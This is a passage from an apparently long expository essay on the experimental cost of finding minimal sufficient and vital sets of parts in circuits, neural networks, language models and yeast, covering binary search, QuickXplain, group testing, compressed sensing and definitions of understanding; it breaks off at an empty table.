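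Adolfi and colleagues also adapt the search to activation patching. The goal is to make a network give its output for one input, y, while it processes other inputs. The experimenter starts with nothing patched and replaces more and more neurons' activations with those from y. Eventually the network gives the desired output on all the other inputs, and binary search finds a point where patching one more neuron achieves this. For 1,000 neurons and 20 other inputs, the search takes about 200 patched runs. The neurons patched by that point can steer the output, though again the group may be much larger than necessary.

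### Removing parts one by one

In a monotone system, a single pass of pruning finds a minimal sufficient set in n experiments. The experimenter silences each part in turn and reactivates it only if the behaviour stops.

To see why the result is minimal, suppose it contained a smaller sufficient set, and let p be a part of the result outside that set. When the experimenter tried silencing p, all the other members of the result were still active, including the whole smaller set. In a monotone system the behaviour would have continued, so the experimenter would have left p silent. But then p would not be in the result, which is a contradiction, so the result contains no smaller sufficient set.

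The order in which parts are tested affects the result here too. In the monotone version of the four-part circuit, the minimal sufficient sets are {A, B} and {A, C, D}. An experimenter who tries to silence the parts in alphabetical order finds that the circuit still works without B but then needs both C and D, and so ends with {A, C, D}. In reverse order, the experimenter can silence D and C, and ends with {A, B}.

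Finding the minimum set can therefore take far more experiments than finding a minimal one, even in a monotone system. In the system with 40 parts and a possible hidden set of 20, one pass of 40 experiments finds a sufficient set of at most 21 parts, but checking whether 20 are enough can take more than 137 billion experiments. For a digit classifier with 34 hidden neurons, Hadad and colleagues needed at most 34 tests for one pass of removals. Their search for small vital sets can take 6,579 tests and gives only a lower limit on the minimum size.

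Without monotonicity, a single pass can keep parts that later removals make unnecessary. Take A, B and C from the eight-part example, and suppose the experimenter tries silencing C first, then B, then A. Silencing C stops the behaviour, so they reactivate C. Silencing B doesn't stop it, so B stays silent. Silencing A does stop it, so they reactivate A. The pass ends with {A, C}, but C became unnecessary once B was silenced, so a second pass removes it.

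Hadad and colleagues show that if the experimenter repeats the passes until nothing changes, the result is always *locally minimal*, meaning that it can't lose any single part. This takes up to n(n + 1)/2 tests, or 500,500 for 1,000 parts. The set may still be much larger than necessary if some parts cancel in pairs, as in their six-part example. In a similar network with one useful neuron and 500 cancelling pairs, the procedure would keep all 1,001 hidden neurons.

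### Removing many parts at once

If only a few parts of a monotone system matter, testing each one separately is wasteful. Ulrich Junker published a faster method, QuickXplain, in 2004. *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (Rodler, 2020) explains the method and proves that it works.

In a system with 1,024 parts, the experimenter first silences the second half. If the behaviour continues, one experiment has eliminated 512 parts. If the behaviour stops, they keep the first half active and split the second half in the same way, until they know which of its parts are needed alongside the first half. They then keep those parts active, silence the rest of the second half, and search the first half.

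If the final set has ten members, this method takes at most 200 experiments. There are ten rounds of halving, at most ten groups in each round contain a member of the final set, and each of those groups has two halves to test. If most parts are needed, the method can take nearly twice as many experiments as removing parts one by one.

QuickXplain comes from work on logical constraints, where a typical task is to find a minimal set of contradictory statements. Suppose a list contains "it rained", "if it rained, the street is wet", "the street is dry", "if it rained, the match was cancelled" and "the match went ahead". The list has two minimal contradictory sets, one about the street and one about the match, and "it rained" belongs to both. This task is monotone because adding statements never removes a contradiction. *Computing Minimal Sets on Propositional Formulae I* (2014) proves monotonicity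 for three general types of logical question. QuickXplain needs only a yes or no for each set it tests, so, as Rodler explains, it works for any monotone property. Those answers could come from running a theorem prover or from testing an animal.

### Finding vital parts

In a monotone system, the experimenter can identify every vital part by silencing each part alone, which takes n experiments. If the behaviour continues without part p, the other parts form a sufficient set without p, so p isn't vital. If the behaviour stops, every sufficient set must include p, because a sufficient set without p would still have been active and, by monotonicity, the behaviour would have continued.

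Only the second half of this proof uses monotonicity. In any system, a part whose loss leaves the behaviour intact is certainly not vital. But a part whose loss stops the behaviour is only a candidate, as A, B and C show:

| Left active | Behaviour? |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | yes |
| A, B | no |
| A, C | yes |
| B, C | no |
| A | yes |
| B | no |
| C | no |
| none | no |

Silencing C alone stops the behaviour, because B then blocks the output. But A can produce the behaviour without B or C, so C isn't essential. An experimenter who silenced only one part at a time would see the behaviour stop with either A or C silenced, and couldn't tell which of them the behaviour depends on.

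The experiments on single parts don't depend on one another's results, so laboratories can run them in any order or at the same time. But when laboratories remove parts one by one, they have to run the experiments in sequence, because each result determines which parts are silent in the next experiment.

If few parts matter, the experimenter can also find the vital parts with fewer than n experiments. They first use QuickXplain to find a minimal sufficient set. That set must contain every vital part, so they then silence only its members, one at a time, with everything else active. For 1,024 parts and a set of ten, this takes at most 210 experiments instead of 1,024.

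In a monotone system, one experiment is also enough to check whether a proposed group is a vital set. Hadad and colleagues prove that a group is such a set exactly when silencing it stops the behaviour of the otherwise intact system. However, there are still a great many possible groups to check.

### Asking about a few parts

An experimenter may only want to know whether a behaviour can survive damage to a particular group of parts. If all other parts stay active, a group of h parts has 2^h silencing patterns to test for each input, or 1,024 for ten parts. Testing them all also shows which combinations of losses the behaviour survives.

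Larger groups are manageable if the experimenter removes only a few parts at a time. Checking whether a behaviour survives the loss of any one or two parts out of 100 takes 5,050 experiments. Covering every possible input is harder, but Adolfi and colleagues show that it is feasible if both the group and the number of inputs to the network are small. With ten parts and ten on/off inputs, it takes about a million runs.

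In a monotone system, a single experiment can be enough. If the behaviour continues when the whole group is silenced, it will also continue when only some of the group is silenced. This inference can fail in other systems. In the three-part example, the behaviour continues when B and C are both silenced, leaving only A, but stops when C alone is silenced. Even a complete set of tests on a group doesn't show what happens when parts outside it fail too.

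Another limited question is which parts respond to a particular concept, such as faces. Neuroscientists sometimes call these *grandmother neurons*, after the idea of a cell that responds only to one's grandmother. Adolfi and colleagues define them using one set of inputs with the concept and one without. A part qualifies if its activity reaches a chosen threshold for every input in the first set and stays below it for every input in the second. With 500 pictures of faces and 500 other pictures, this takes 1,000 recorded runs and no interventions, however many neurons the network has. Each run must record the activity of every part, whereas the other searches need only the final output.

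Such a recording doesn't show that a part affects the behaviour. Part B in the original four-part circuit would pass this test for the input signal, but silencing it alone doesn't stop the behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues therefore suggest an optional second step: silencing or activating the selected neurons and checking whether the behaviour changes. If five neurons pass the first test, silencing each separately for all 1,000 pictures adds 5,000 runs.

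### Costs and uses

In this table, n is the number of parts in the system, k is the size of the set that the experimenter finds, and h is the size of a group chosen beforehand. All the searches for sufficient sets assume that the behaviour occurs when every part is active and does not occur when every part is silent.

| Question | Experiments | Further assumption | What the experimenter can then predict or control |
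|---|---|---|---|
| Find a quasi-minimal set | log₂(n), or 10 for 1,000 parts | none | the set works alone, and silencing its breaking point stops it |
| Find a locally minimal set | up to n(n + 1)/2, or 500,500 for 1,000 parts | none | the set works alone, and silencing any one member stops it |
| Find a minimal sufficient set | n, or about 2k × log₂(n) at most with QuickXplain | monotone system | the set works alone, and silencing any one or more members stops it |
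| Find all the vital parts | n | monotone system | silencing any of them stops the behaviour, whatever else is silent |
| Is a given group a vital set? | 1 | monotone system | if so, silencing the group stops the behaviour, whatever else is silent |
| Which losses within a group does the behaviour survive? | up to 2^h per input, or 1,024 for ten parts | everything outside the group stays active | the result of any damage within the group, for the tested inputs |
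| Which parts respond selectively to a concept? | one recorded run per input | the experimenter can record every part | which parts signal the concept in the tested inputs; control requires a further test |

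## Which kinds of structure reduce the number, and do real systems have them?

The eLife referees' main objection to Ramaswamy's proofs was that the hardest circuit may be nothing like a typical one. Depending on luck, an experimenter might need only a few experiments or a great many, and the proofs don't show which.

Ramaswamy's own clique circuits show how large the difference can be. With 1,000 interneurons and k = 20, there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ sets of 20 that could form a clique. But if each pair is connected at random with probability 1/2, the largest clique usually has only 15 members. A program can confirm this by building cliques one member at a time, which produces about 280 billion of them and is a long but feasible calculation. Denser random wiring is harder to search. If nine pairs in ten are connected, there are more than 10³⁷ cliques. Whether the typical case is easy therefore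 depends on which systems we mean.

The referees suggested asking the six questions about more realistic systems, where "performing the task" would mean doing it well enough. They proposed a circuit that John Hopfield and Carlos Brody published in 2000, which they considered understandable, and a deep artificial network, for which they suspected that nobody could answer the questions. Adolfi and colleagues later proved NP-hardness for such networks, though again only in the worst case. The referees also described an idealised deep network in which deleting any neuron lowers performance. Such a network is monotone, so its vital parts are easy to find, but its minimum sufficient set may still be hard to find.

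Their simplest suggestion was a linear network, whose output is the sum of separate contributions from its parts, plus noise. Without noise, an experimenter who can measure the size of the output needs n + 1 experiments, one on the intact network and one with each of the n parts silenced. Each change in output gives one part's contribution, and adding these changes predicts the effect of silencing any group of parts.

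In a linear network, the questions are easy only in some cases, although the referees expected them to be easy and wrote that otherwise one should worry. They are easy if every contribution is positive and the task only requires a large enough total, because the experimenter can keep the largest contributions and drop the rest. They can be hard if the output has to stay at its normal value. Suppose five parts contribute 8, −5, −3, 14 and 20. The total is 34, and silencing the first three parts leaves it at 34. To find the minimum sufficient set, the experimenter has to find the largest group of contributions that add up to zero. With many parts and numbers with many digits, this is a version of the *subset-sum problem*, which is NP-hard. The calculation can therefore be very long even when a linear network needs few experiments.

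### Interactions between parts

Most systems aren't linear, but an experimenter can still describe any of them as a sum by adding terms for groups of parts. In the four-part circuit from the beginning, let A equal 1 if part A is active and 0 if it is silent, and likewise for B, C and D. The output is then

AB − ABC + ACD,

where 1 means that the behaviour occurs and 0 that it doesn't. With all four parts active, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. With only D silent, it is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. These three terms reproduce all 16 rows of the table.

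Each product is an *interaction term*, and its order is the number of parts in it. The *interaction order* of a system is the order of its highest term, which is 3 here. It is the largest number of parts whose joint effect cannot be built up from the effects of smaller groups. A system of n parts has 2ⁿ possible terms, one for each group, including a constant for the empty group. A limit on the order reduces this number:

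| Highest order | 100 parts | 302 parts | 1,000 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 303 | 1,001 |
| 2 | 5,051 | 45,754 | 500,501 |
| 3 | 166,751 | 4.6 million | 167 million |
| 5 | 79 million | 21 billion | 8.3 trillion |
| no limit | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 8 × 10⁹⁰ | 10³⁰¹ |

If the order is at most d, there are C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) possible terms, and the same number of experiments is enough to find them all. For 100 parts and d = 2, the experimenter tests the intact system, then silences each part alone and each pair together. After these 5,051 experiments, they can calculate the result of every other silencing pattern.

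Noam Nisan and Mario Szegedy proved in the 1990s that a yes-or-no readout of order d can depend on at most d × 2^(d−1) of a system's parts, however many the system contains. The limit is four parts for order 2 and 12 for order 3. A behaviour that involves hundreds of parts can therefore have a low order only if the readout is graded, or if the low-order terms approximate the behaviour rather than describe it exactly.

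Redundancy raises the order. If any one of 20 interchangeable parts is enough to produce the behaviour, the behaviour stops only when all 20 are silent, so the order is 20. An experimenter who silences parts in small groups will see no effect. In the notation above, this system has 1,048,575 non-zero terms. If the letters stand for silent parts instead of active ones, it has only one term besides the constant, but the order is still 20.

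### When most of the terms are zero

Researchers often hope that only a few terms matter, without knowing which ones. *Compressed sensing* is a group of methods for this situation. Mathematicians developed it in the 2000s to reconstruct signals from few measurements. Each experiment silences a random selection of parts, so its result mixes many effects. Researchers then use a regression that penalises non-zero effects to look for a small set that explains all the results.

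*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu et al., 2026) uses a theory in which finding the k effects that matter among N possible ones takes on the order of k × log(N/k) experiments. A system of 100 parts has 5,051 possible terms up to order 2. If 20 of them are non-zero, the formula gives about 160 with base-2 logarithms. It leaves out a constant factor, so a few hundred experiments might be enough. This requires the remaining effects and the noise to be small. The regression also has to include the right terms. If it stops at pairs and there is a large third-order term, that term will look like noise or distort the estimates for the pairs.

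An experimenter who accepts an approximate answer doesn't have to assume that few terms matter. *Learning low-degree functions from a logarithmic number of random queries* (Eskenazis and Ivanisvili, 2021) assumes only that the order is at most d and that the output stays between −1 and 1. It uses *Fourier terms*, each of which depends on whether the number of silent members in a group is even or odd. The method estimates every Fourier term up to order d from the same random experiments, then discards those with small estimates. Because the output is bounded, only a few terms can be large, and an inequality from the 1930s limits how much the small ones can add up to.

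Older methods needed a number of experiments that grew as n^d × log n. With the new method, the number grows only as log n, and Eskenazis and Ivanisvili prove that no method can do better than log₂(n) if the answer has to be right with very high probability. The total can still be huge for a given system size, because it contains a factor of 1/ε^(d+1), where ε is the permitted average squared error. With d = 2 and ε = 0.01, that factor is a million. *Low-degree learning and the metric entropy of polynomials* (2022) extends the theory to systems that have this structure only approximately, with a small remainder outside a limited number of low-order terms.

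"Approximate" here means accurate on average over random silencing patterns. For the 20 interchangeable parts, always predicting that the behaviour continues would be an excellent approximation, since random silencing stops it only about once in a million experiments. But this prediction would miss what an experimenter most wants to know about these parts, which is that the behaviour needs at least one of them.

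*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) presents a practical method for systems of up to about 1,000 parts. It chooses silencing patterns that sort the Fourier terms into 256 bins and add up the terms in each bin. If few terms are large, most of them end up in a bin with no other large term. The experimenter then repeats the experiments with shifted patterns, which change a term's sign depending on the parts in the term. An error-correcting code, like those that protect data during transmission, turns these signs into a list of those parts. With Kang and colleagues' settings, a system of 1,000 parts takes about 38,000 experiments, compared with 8.3 trillion possible terms up to order five. These settings suit terms up to about that order, and Kang and colleagues warn that the method can fail if the system isn't sparse.

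### When most of the parts do nothing

A system may also be simple because its behaviour depends on only k of its n parts, however complicated the interactions among those k parts are. Finding them takes 2ᵏ + k × log₂(n) experiments, to within a modest factor.

The experimenter tests random silencing patterns until two of them give different results. The binary search for a breaking point, run between these two patterns, takes about log₂(n) experiments to identify one part that matters. The experimenter then looks for two patterns that silence the same known parts but still give different results, and searches between them for another part. If no such pair turns up, the known parts are probably the only ones that matter.

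For five parts among 1,000, the formula gives 32 + 50 = 82. The 2ᵏ term is needed because a part might matter only when the others are in one particular combination, which random patterns take a while to hit. This term also makes the method useless when many parts matter, since it exceeds a billion at k = 30.

The number of experiments falls further if there is no redundancy, so that the behaviour occurs exactly when a few vital parts are all active. This is the *group testing* problem, which became known during the Second World War as a way to screen soldiers' blood samples in batches. The experimenter silences a group of parts, and if the behaviour continues, none of them is vital. If it stops, the experimenter can find a vital part by repeatedly halving the group. If exactly five of 1,000 parts are known to be vital, finding each one takes at most ten experiments, so finding all five takes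 at most 50. No method can guarantee fewer than 43, because there are about 8.25 trillion possible sets of five, and 42 yes-or-no answers can distinguish only about 4.4 trillion.

A single backup undermines this reasoning, because if another part can take over from a silenced one, the behaviour continues and the experimenter wrongly concludes that nothing in the group matters.

### Words and attention heads in language models

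Kang and colleagues tested SPEX by hiding words or sentences from a language model, so the parts in their experiments are pieces of the input, not components of the network. In the film review "Her acting never fails to impress", for example, "never" and "fails" have a joint effect that neither has alone. For long inputs, sums that included such interactions predicted the model's output up to 20% better than methods that score each word separately. The test used 10,000 random maskings of each input.

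Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, got equally accurate results with about a tenth of the runs. They had noticed that large interactions are usually *hierarchical*: if a group of words has a large term, the smaller groups made by removing one word usually do too. In 20 examples from each of two tasks, this was true of more than 80% of the smaller groups. Decision trees are good at finding such patterns, so Butler and colleagues train trees to imitate the model's responses and calculate the interactions from the trees. About 200 terms were enough for full accuracy, even for reviews of several hundred words. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) speeds up the calculation of interactions from deep trees but doesn't reduce the number of runs.

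The hierarchy result partly reflects the method, because Butler and colleagues measured it on interactions that SPEX had found, and SPEX looks mainly for orders up to five. However, they used SPEX until its terms explained more than 90% of the variation in the output, so high-order terms can't have contributed much to the responses to random maskings, though they could still decide the result in rare cases. The trees did poorly on an artificial function that Butler and colleagues built from ten random groups of five parts, without any of the smaller terms.

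Other researchers avoid the limit on order by testing every masking, which is feasible only when the number of words or phrases, n, is small. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that the largest 3% to 5% of interactions closely reproduce a model's output over all 2ⁿ maskings. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports that most interactions were close to zero for 20 randomly chosen inputs, across several models and datasets.

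This is good evidence against the worst case for short inputs, since a large interaction of any order would have shown up, but it doesn't show how the number of interactions grows with input length. With ten words, 3% of the possible terms is about 31. With 100 words, the same 3% would be about 4 × 10²⁸. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) gives conditions under which only a few interactions matter. One condition is that interactions among very many inputs are negligible, which excludes the hardest systems.

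Experiments on the networks' internal parts bear more directly on how mechanisms work. Butler and colleagues studied *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one word to another, in a language model with 1,024 of them. They took 96 heads from three neighbouring layers and silenced a different random selection of them 5,000 times, measuring how many of 120 history questions the model answered correctly. Each measurement took 1.7 seconds. They did this for early, middle and late layers, and interactions between heads in the same layer explained more of the variation in accuracy in the late layers. They also used the results to choose which heads to remove, and the model was more accurate when they took interactions into account than when they only added up the heads' separate effects.

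Bair and colleagues looked for the heads that matter most for a given skill. They estimated only the heads' separate effects, treating all interactions as noise, and this worked well. In the same type of model, they did 100 runs, each of which tested the model on a whole set of questions with a random group of heads silenced. These runs identified five heads whose removal lowered the score on a set of maths problems by 48 percentage points. Silencing the heads one at a time took 1,024 runs and also led to a 48-point drop. A search that chose the five heads one after another took 5,120 runs and led to a 55-point drop. Across six models, removing five heads lowered scores by 23 to 61 points on the maths problems and by about one point on general language tests.

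So a few heads matter a great deal for this skill, but they are not sufficient, because the models did badly when Bair and colleagues kept those heads and silenced most of the others. The method also did not reproduce the full ranking found by silencing heads one at a time. Depending on the number of runs, only a third to a half of its top five heads were in that ranking's top five. Two heads accounted for most of the drop, and the rest were hard to tell apart. This kind of search assumes that effects add, so it could easily miss a group of heads that back one another up.

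### Connections between neurons

Sparse methods suit the mapping of connections to a neuron because most nearby neurons don't connect to it, and the currents from those that do roughly add up. *Reconstruction of Sparse Circuits Using Multi-neuronal Excitation (RESCUME)* (2012) proposed stimulating many neurons at once, because most trials with a single neuron produce no response. *Online neural connectivity estimation with ensemble stimulation* (Draelos, Naumann and Pearson, 2020) adapted group testing to noisy recordings, with a number of tests that grows only as the logarithm of the number of neurons. *Compressive sensing of functional connectivity maps from patterned optogenetic stimulation* (Navarro and Oweiss, 2023) used a simulated network to study how accuracy depends on how sparse the connections are and how much of the network the experimenter can observe.

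Triplett, Gajowa and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid learning of neural circuitry from holographic ensemble stimulation*, made the idea work in slices of living cortex. They used holograms to shine light on groups of light-sensitive neurons while recording the current in one other neuron. Across all their experiments, they tested about 12,000 targets and mapped the circuitry about ten times as fast as existing methods.

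Ordinary compressed sensing performs badly in this setting because the experimenter doesn't know exactly which stimulated neurons fired. Even a neuron that fires may not release any transmitter, and the recorded neuron also receives currents unrelated to the light. Triplett and colleagues therefore estimate which neurons fired as well as which are connected. In a simulation with 1,000 candidate neurons, one in ten of them connected, their algorithm needed 30 seconds of stimulation to reach an accuracy that an earlier algorithm reached only after more than 30 minutes. A standard compressed sensing algorithm never found the true connections, even though the researchers gave it the correct number.

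These experiments confirm that connections are sparse enough to map quickly. But the result is a wiring diagram, and Ramaswamy's circuits are hard to understand even with one.

Hallacy, Yonar and colleagues (2024), in *Compressed sensing based approach identifies modular neural circuitry driving learned pathogen avoidance*, applied compressed sensing to behaviour to find which neurons the worm *C. elegans* needs for its learned avoidance of harmful bacteria. The later version of the paper describes 29 strains of worm, each with a different combination of neurons that light silences. Together the combinations cover 87 classes of neuron, so the researchers had far fewer combinations than unknowns and relied on only a few classes being important. They found that one set of neurons drives worms to leave a patch of the bacteria and a different set keeps them from going back. Twenty-nine combinations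 were too few to also test the 3,741 possible interactions between pairs of classes.

### Neurons that add up their inputs

If single neurons respond to their inputs in simple ways, learning their rules takes far fewer experiments. Lynn (2025), in *Simple low-dimensional computations explain variability in neuronal activity*, tested whether they do, using recordings from mice and worms. His model gives each input a fixed weight, adds up the weights of the active inputs, and turns the total into a probability of firing.

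| Recording | Neurons recorded | Inputs the model needs for a typical neuron | Share of the neuron's variability explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse hippocampus | 1,485 | 214 | more than 90% |
| Mouse visual cortex, viewing natural images | 11,445 | 108 | 91% |
| *C. elegans* brain | 128 | 5 | 62% |

The model could have failed this test. It would explain none of the variability of a neuron that fired when exactly one of two inputs was active, because neither input alone would predict the neuron's firing. In the hippocampus, the model also predicted 99.85% of the correlations between a neuron and pairs of other neurons to within experimental error, though Lynn hadn't fitted it to those correlations.

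The data are recordings of undisturbed activity, so the weights may reflect common causes instead of connections, as Lynn acknowledges. The recordings also contain only the combinations of inputs that occurred naturally. If a neuron responds in a special way to a rare combination, the recordings are unlikely to show it.

Even if every neuron works like this, the circuit can still be as hard to understand as those in the proofs. Lynn's model adds up a neuron's inputs without interactions, then turns the total into a probability, and this second step can create interactions. For example, a neuron that fires only when all 20 of its inputs are active fits his model, although its response is an interaction term of order 20. Ramaswamy's interneurons and the threshold neurons in Sharma and Srivastava's circuits also fit it. Simple neurons would help mainly with a plan like that of Haspel and colleagues,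 who want to learn each neuron's rule from recordings.

Brain activity may also look simple because the task is simple. In many experiments, a few patterns of joint activity account for most of what hundreds of neurons do. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, show that the number of such patterns can't exceed a measure of the task's complexity, which depends on how varied the task is and how smoothly the activity changes during it. Recordings from monkeys that reached in eight directions agreed with this theory. In such a task, recording more neurons wouldn't reveal richer activity. According to the theory, the number of neurons an experimenter has to record grows only as the logarithm of the task's complexity. But the theory describes activity during the task, not what would happen if someone silenced part of the circuit.

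### Double and triple mutants in yeast

Yeast provides the largest direct test of interactions, because geneticists can alter its genes in chosen combinations and measure how well each strain grows. Two genes interact if a strain with both altered grows better or worse than expected from the effects of the two single changes. Costanzo and colleagues made more than 23 million double mutants and found about 900,000 interactions, so only about 4% of the pairs interacted (*A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, 2016).

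Kuzmin and colleagues made about 200,000 triple-mutant yeast strains for *Systematic analysis of complex genetic interactions* (2018). They found that interactions among three genes tended to be weaker than those between two, but estimated that there are about 100 times as many three-gene interactions. Yeast has around 6,000 genes, which form about 18 million pairs and 36 billion triples. Even with 100 times as many interactions, well over 99% of the triples would have none, but there would still be tens of millions of interactions to find. By the formula for compressed sensing, finding them would take hundreds of millions of experiments. The hundredfold estimate is also based on only about one in 180,000 triples, and triple mutants can't reveal interactions among four or more genes.

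### Backup parts and high orders

Some systems compensate for damage, which makes it harder to tell which parts they normally use. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the language model GPT-2 Small continues sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When they silenced the attention heads that copy the right name, Mary, to the output, other heads that had contributed little before took over. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation between whole layers. It occurred even in models trained without *dropout*, which silences random parts during training and so might encourage backups. Lynn's models of mouse neurons also suggest a lot of redundancy, because they still predicted a neuron's activity accurately after he removed most of its inputs, though he removed them only in the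 model and not in the animal.

An experiment can reveal a set of c interchangeable parts only if it silences all c of them. When each part has an even chance of being silent, this happens on average once in 2ᶜ experiments. In 5,000 such experiments, like those of Butler and colleagues on attention heads, any particular set of eight would be silent together about 20 times, but a set of 20 would almost certainly never be silent together.

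Silencing fewer parts makes backups even harder to find. If each part has a 10% chance of being silenced, all four parts in a set are silenced together in only one of every 10,000 experiments on average. But silencing half of the parts causes a different problem if some are vital. If there are nine vital parts, they all stay active in only one of every 512 experiments on average, and the behaviour fails in the other 511. Butler and colleagues reduced this problem by silencing heads in only three layers at a time and scaling up the output of the remaining heads.

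In small systems, researchers can avoid the choice by testing every combination. Sailer and Harms (2017), in *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype–Phenotype Maps*, reanalysed seven sets of experiments that had done this for a few mutations each. They first corrected for apparent interactions that arise only because effects multiply instead of adding. Interactions among three or more mutations remained in all seven and accounted for between 2.2% and 31% of the variation, with an average of 12.7%. A model limited to pairs would therefore have predicted most of the variation in these systems but been wrong about some combinations. At the other extreme, if a system's output depends on whether an odd number of its parts is active, a single Fourier term containing every part accounts for all of the variation, and a model limited to pairs would do no better than chance.

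## Is a short description that predicts well enough to count as understanding?

A model that predicts most results but is wrong about some combinations of parts would fail Ramaswamy's test, which requires quick, exact answers to six questions about sufficient and vital sets. Many scientists might still accept such a model if it were simple enough. The eLife referees of Ramaswamy's paper noted that people usually define understanding directly, as a short description of what a circuit computes and an algorithm for computing it. By that definition, they wrote, someone might understand a circuit without being able to answer any of the six questions.

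Their example is the *synfire chain*, in which groups of neurons fire one after another. Suppose a chain has ten groups of 100 neurons. Each neuron receives connections from 50 neurons in the previous group and fires if at least 30 of them fire together. A volley in the first group sets off the second, and so on to the last, which triggers the behaviour. This short description explains what the chain does and how. It also implies that no single neuron is vital, because silencing one leaves every neuron in the next group with at least 49 active inputs. It leaves out the exact pattern of the 45,000 connections, on which the smallest sufficient set depends, but most neuroscientists would probably not feel that they were missing much.

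*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) similarly describes the usual aim as a simplified story about how a system transforms information. One such story is that the brain's visual areas gradually "untangle" images, grouping different views of one object together and separating them from views of other objects. Researchers can derive predictions from this story even though it isn't a quantitative model. Lindsay also quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's warning that understanding and misunderstanding often give the same pleasure, and recommends testing each story with new experiments.

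### How short can the description be?

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) make shortness the central requirement for understanding. A player who follows three rules never loses at tic-tac-toe, although there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody has found anything similar for Go. Experts have long tried to explain good play in books, but any small set of rules leaves out much that would improve a player's game. Lillicrap and Kording estimate that there are about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ plausible Go games, so a rule that excludes half of them helps very little.

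The number of games can't be the whole explanation, because the system with 40 parts and a hidden set of 20 has 1.1 trillion silencing patterns, yet a few sentences describe it completely. Failed attempts at compression are better evidence. Lillicrap and Kording reported in 2019 that researchers could not readily shrink networks that classify photographs below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, or turn even simple digit-reading networks into something people could follow. They allow that someone may eventually find a better description.

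Lillicrap and Kording suspect that neural networks are hard to describe briefly because the world is complex. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and clowns often hold them. These facts don't follow from a general principle, so a network that has learned them has to store them, and an accurate description of the network has to include them. They expect compact models to work where the world is simple, as it is for the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head moves.

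Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording therefore suggest that neuroscientists ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly says that the designers of current AI models specify how the models learn but not what they learn. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) proposes that a theory of learning could support the study of trained networks. It adds that researchers who look for mechanisms still share no formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

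However, a recipe only helps someone build another network, or a better one. It doesn't show which neurons produce a particular behaviour in a particular network or patient. Lindsay is also less pessimistic about trained networks, and thinks it is reasonable to expect some description shorter than a list of every weight and activity value. If extensive attempts to find one failed, that would be an important finding for neuroscientists.

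*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) scores explanations of neural networks by description length, using measures of faithfulness and complexity as substitutes in practice. It acknowledges that standard complexity is a poor model of human readers because it assumes unlimited computing power. Ramaswamy's clique circuits, for example, have short descriptions, but a reader may not be able to work out the smallest sufficient set from them in a lifetime.

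### Changing behaviour with few interventions

The biologist Yuri Lazebnik suggested in 2002 that someone who understands a system should be able to fix it. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (Gurushankar and Grover, 2021) turns this into a formal definition. To have reverse-engineered a system, a person must produce a short program that takes a desired behaviour and finds the smallest set of interventions that would produce it. Each intervention changes what one part computes at one moment. The program must be too short to store a table of every possible intervention, and it may try only a limited number of interventions on the system.

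In one example, a network delivers two bits, a and b, to each of two outputs. One link carries a directly to the first output, and another carries b directly to the second. A third link, shared by both outputs, carries a bit showing whether a and b differ, so the missing bit can be recovered at each output. To change only one output, the experimenter intervenes on its direct link. To change both, they intervene on the shared link. A program containing these two instructions is enough to control which outputs change.

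Gurushankar and Grover are thinking of brain implants, which doctors have used to treat depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder and addiction. Each additional site may require more surgery. But they see no natural reason to minimize interventions in artificial networks, where changing many parts is easy.

Their definition requires more than a rough picture of what excites what. To put numbers on another of their examples, suppose a "hotspot" in the brain's reward network sends a signal of 10, a "coldspot" counteracts it, and doctors want two other regions each to receive 8. If both regions receive the hotspot's signal minus the coldspot's, one intervention that sets the coldspot's signal to 2 is enough. But if one region receives the hotspot's signal *divided by* the coldspot's, that region needs a coldspot signal of 1.25 while the other still needs 2. The doctors then have to intervene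 in two places, even though a diagram with plus and minus signs would look the same in both cases.

No method can meet this standard for every system. If each part can hold any fraction, such systems can carry out any computation that a computer can. A system needs no interventions exactly when it already behaves as desired, so the method would have to decide whether an arbitrary program has a given behaviour. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no program can always do this. If each part has only finitely many possible values, the problem can be solved in principle, though perhaps not quickly. Adolfi and colleagues' closely related question about patching is NP-complete even for one input.

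Some neuroscientists deny that control amounts to understanding. Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, point to the slow movements of people with Parkinson's disease. Loss of dopamine causes the slowness, and medication that raises dopamine partly reverses it, but neither fact explains why the loss makes people slow. Experiments on patients' movements suggested that the patients lack an implicit motivation to move fast. Gurushankar and Grover would also want more than one successful drug, since their program has to find the best interventions for a range of goals. But it could do that without explaining why any of the interventions work.

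### Checking an account with random experiments

Whichever definition scientists prefer, they need to know whether an account of a system predicts correctly. They can use random tests, as in Angluin's substitute for an equivalence oracle, and the number they need is easy to derive. Suppose the account is wrong about at least a fraction ε of all possible experiments. If the experimenter picks one at random, the account predicts it correctly with probability at most 1 − ε. The chance that it predicts m independently chosen experiments correctly is therefore at most (1 − ε)^m. Since 1 − ε is never greater than e^(−ε), this chance is at most e^(−εm). To bring it down to δ, the experimenter needs

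m = ln(1/δ)/ε

experiments. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, ln(20) is about 3, so m is about 300. The number of parts doesn't appear in the formula, so 300 experiments are as good a check for a billion parts as for a hundred.

| Account is wrong about at least | Experiments for a 95% chance of exposing it | For a 99.9% chance |
|---|---|---|
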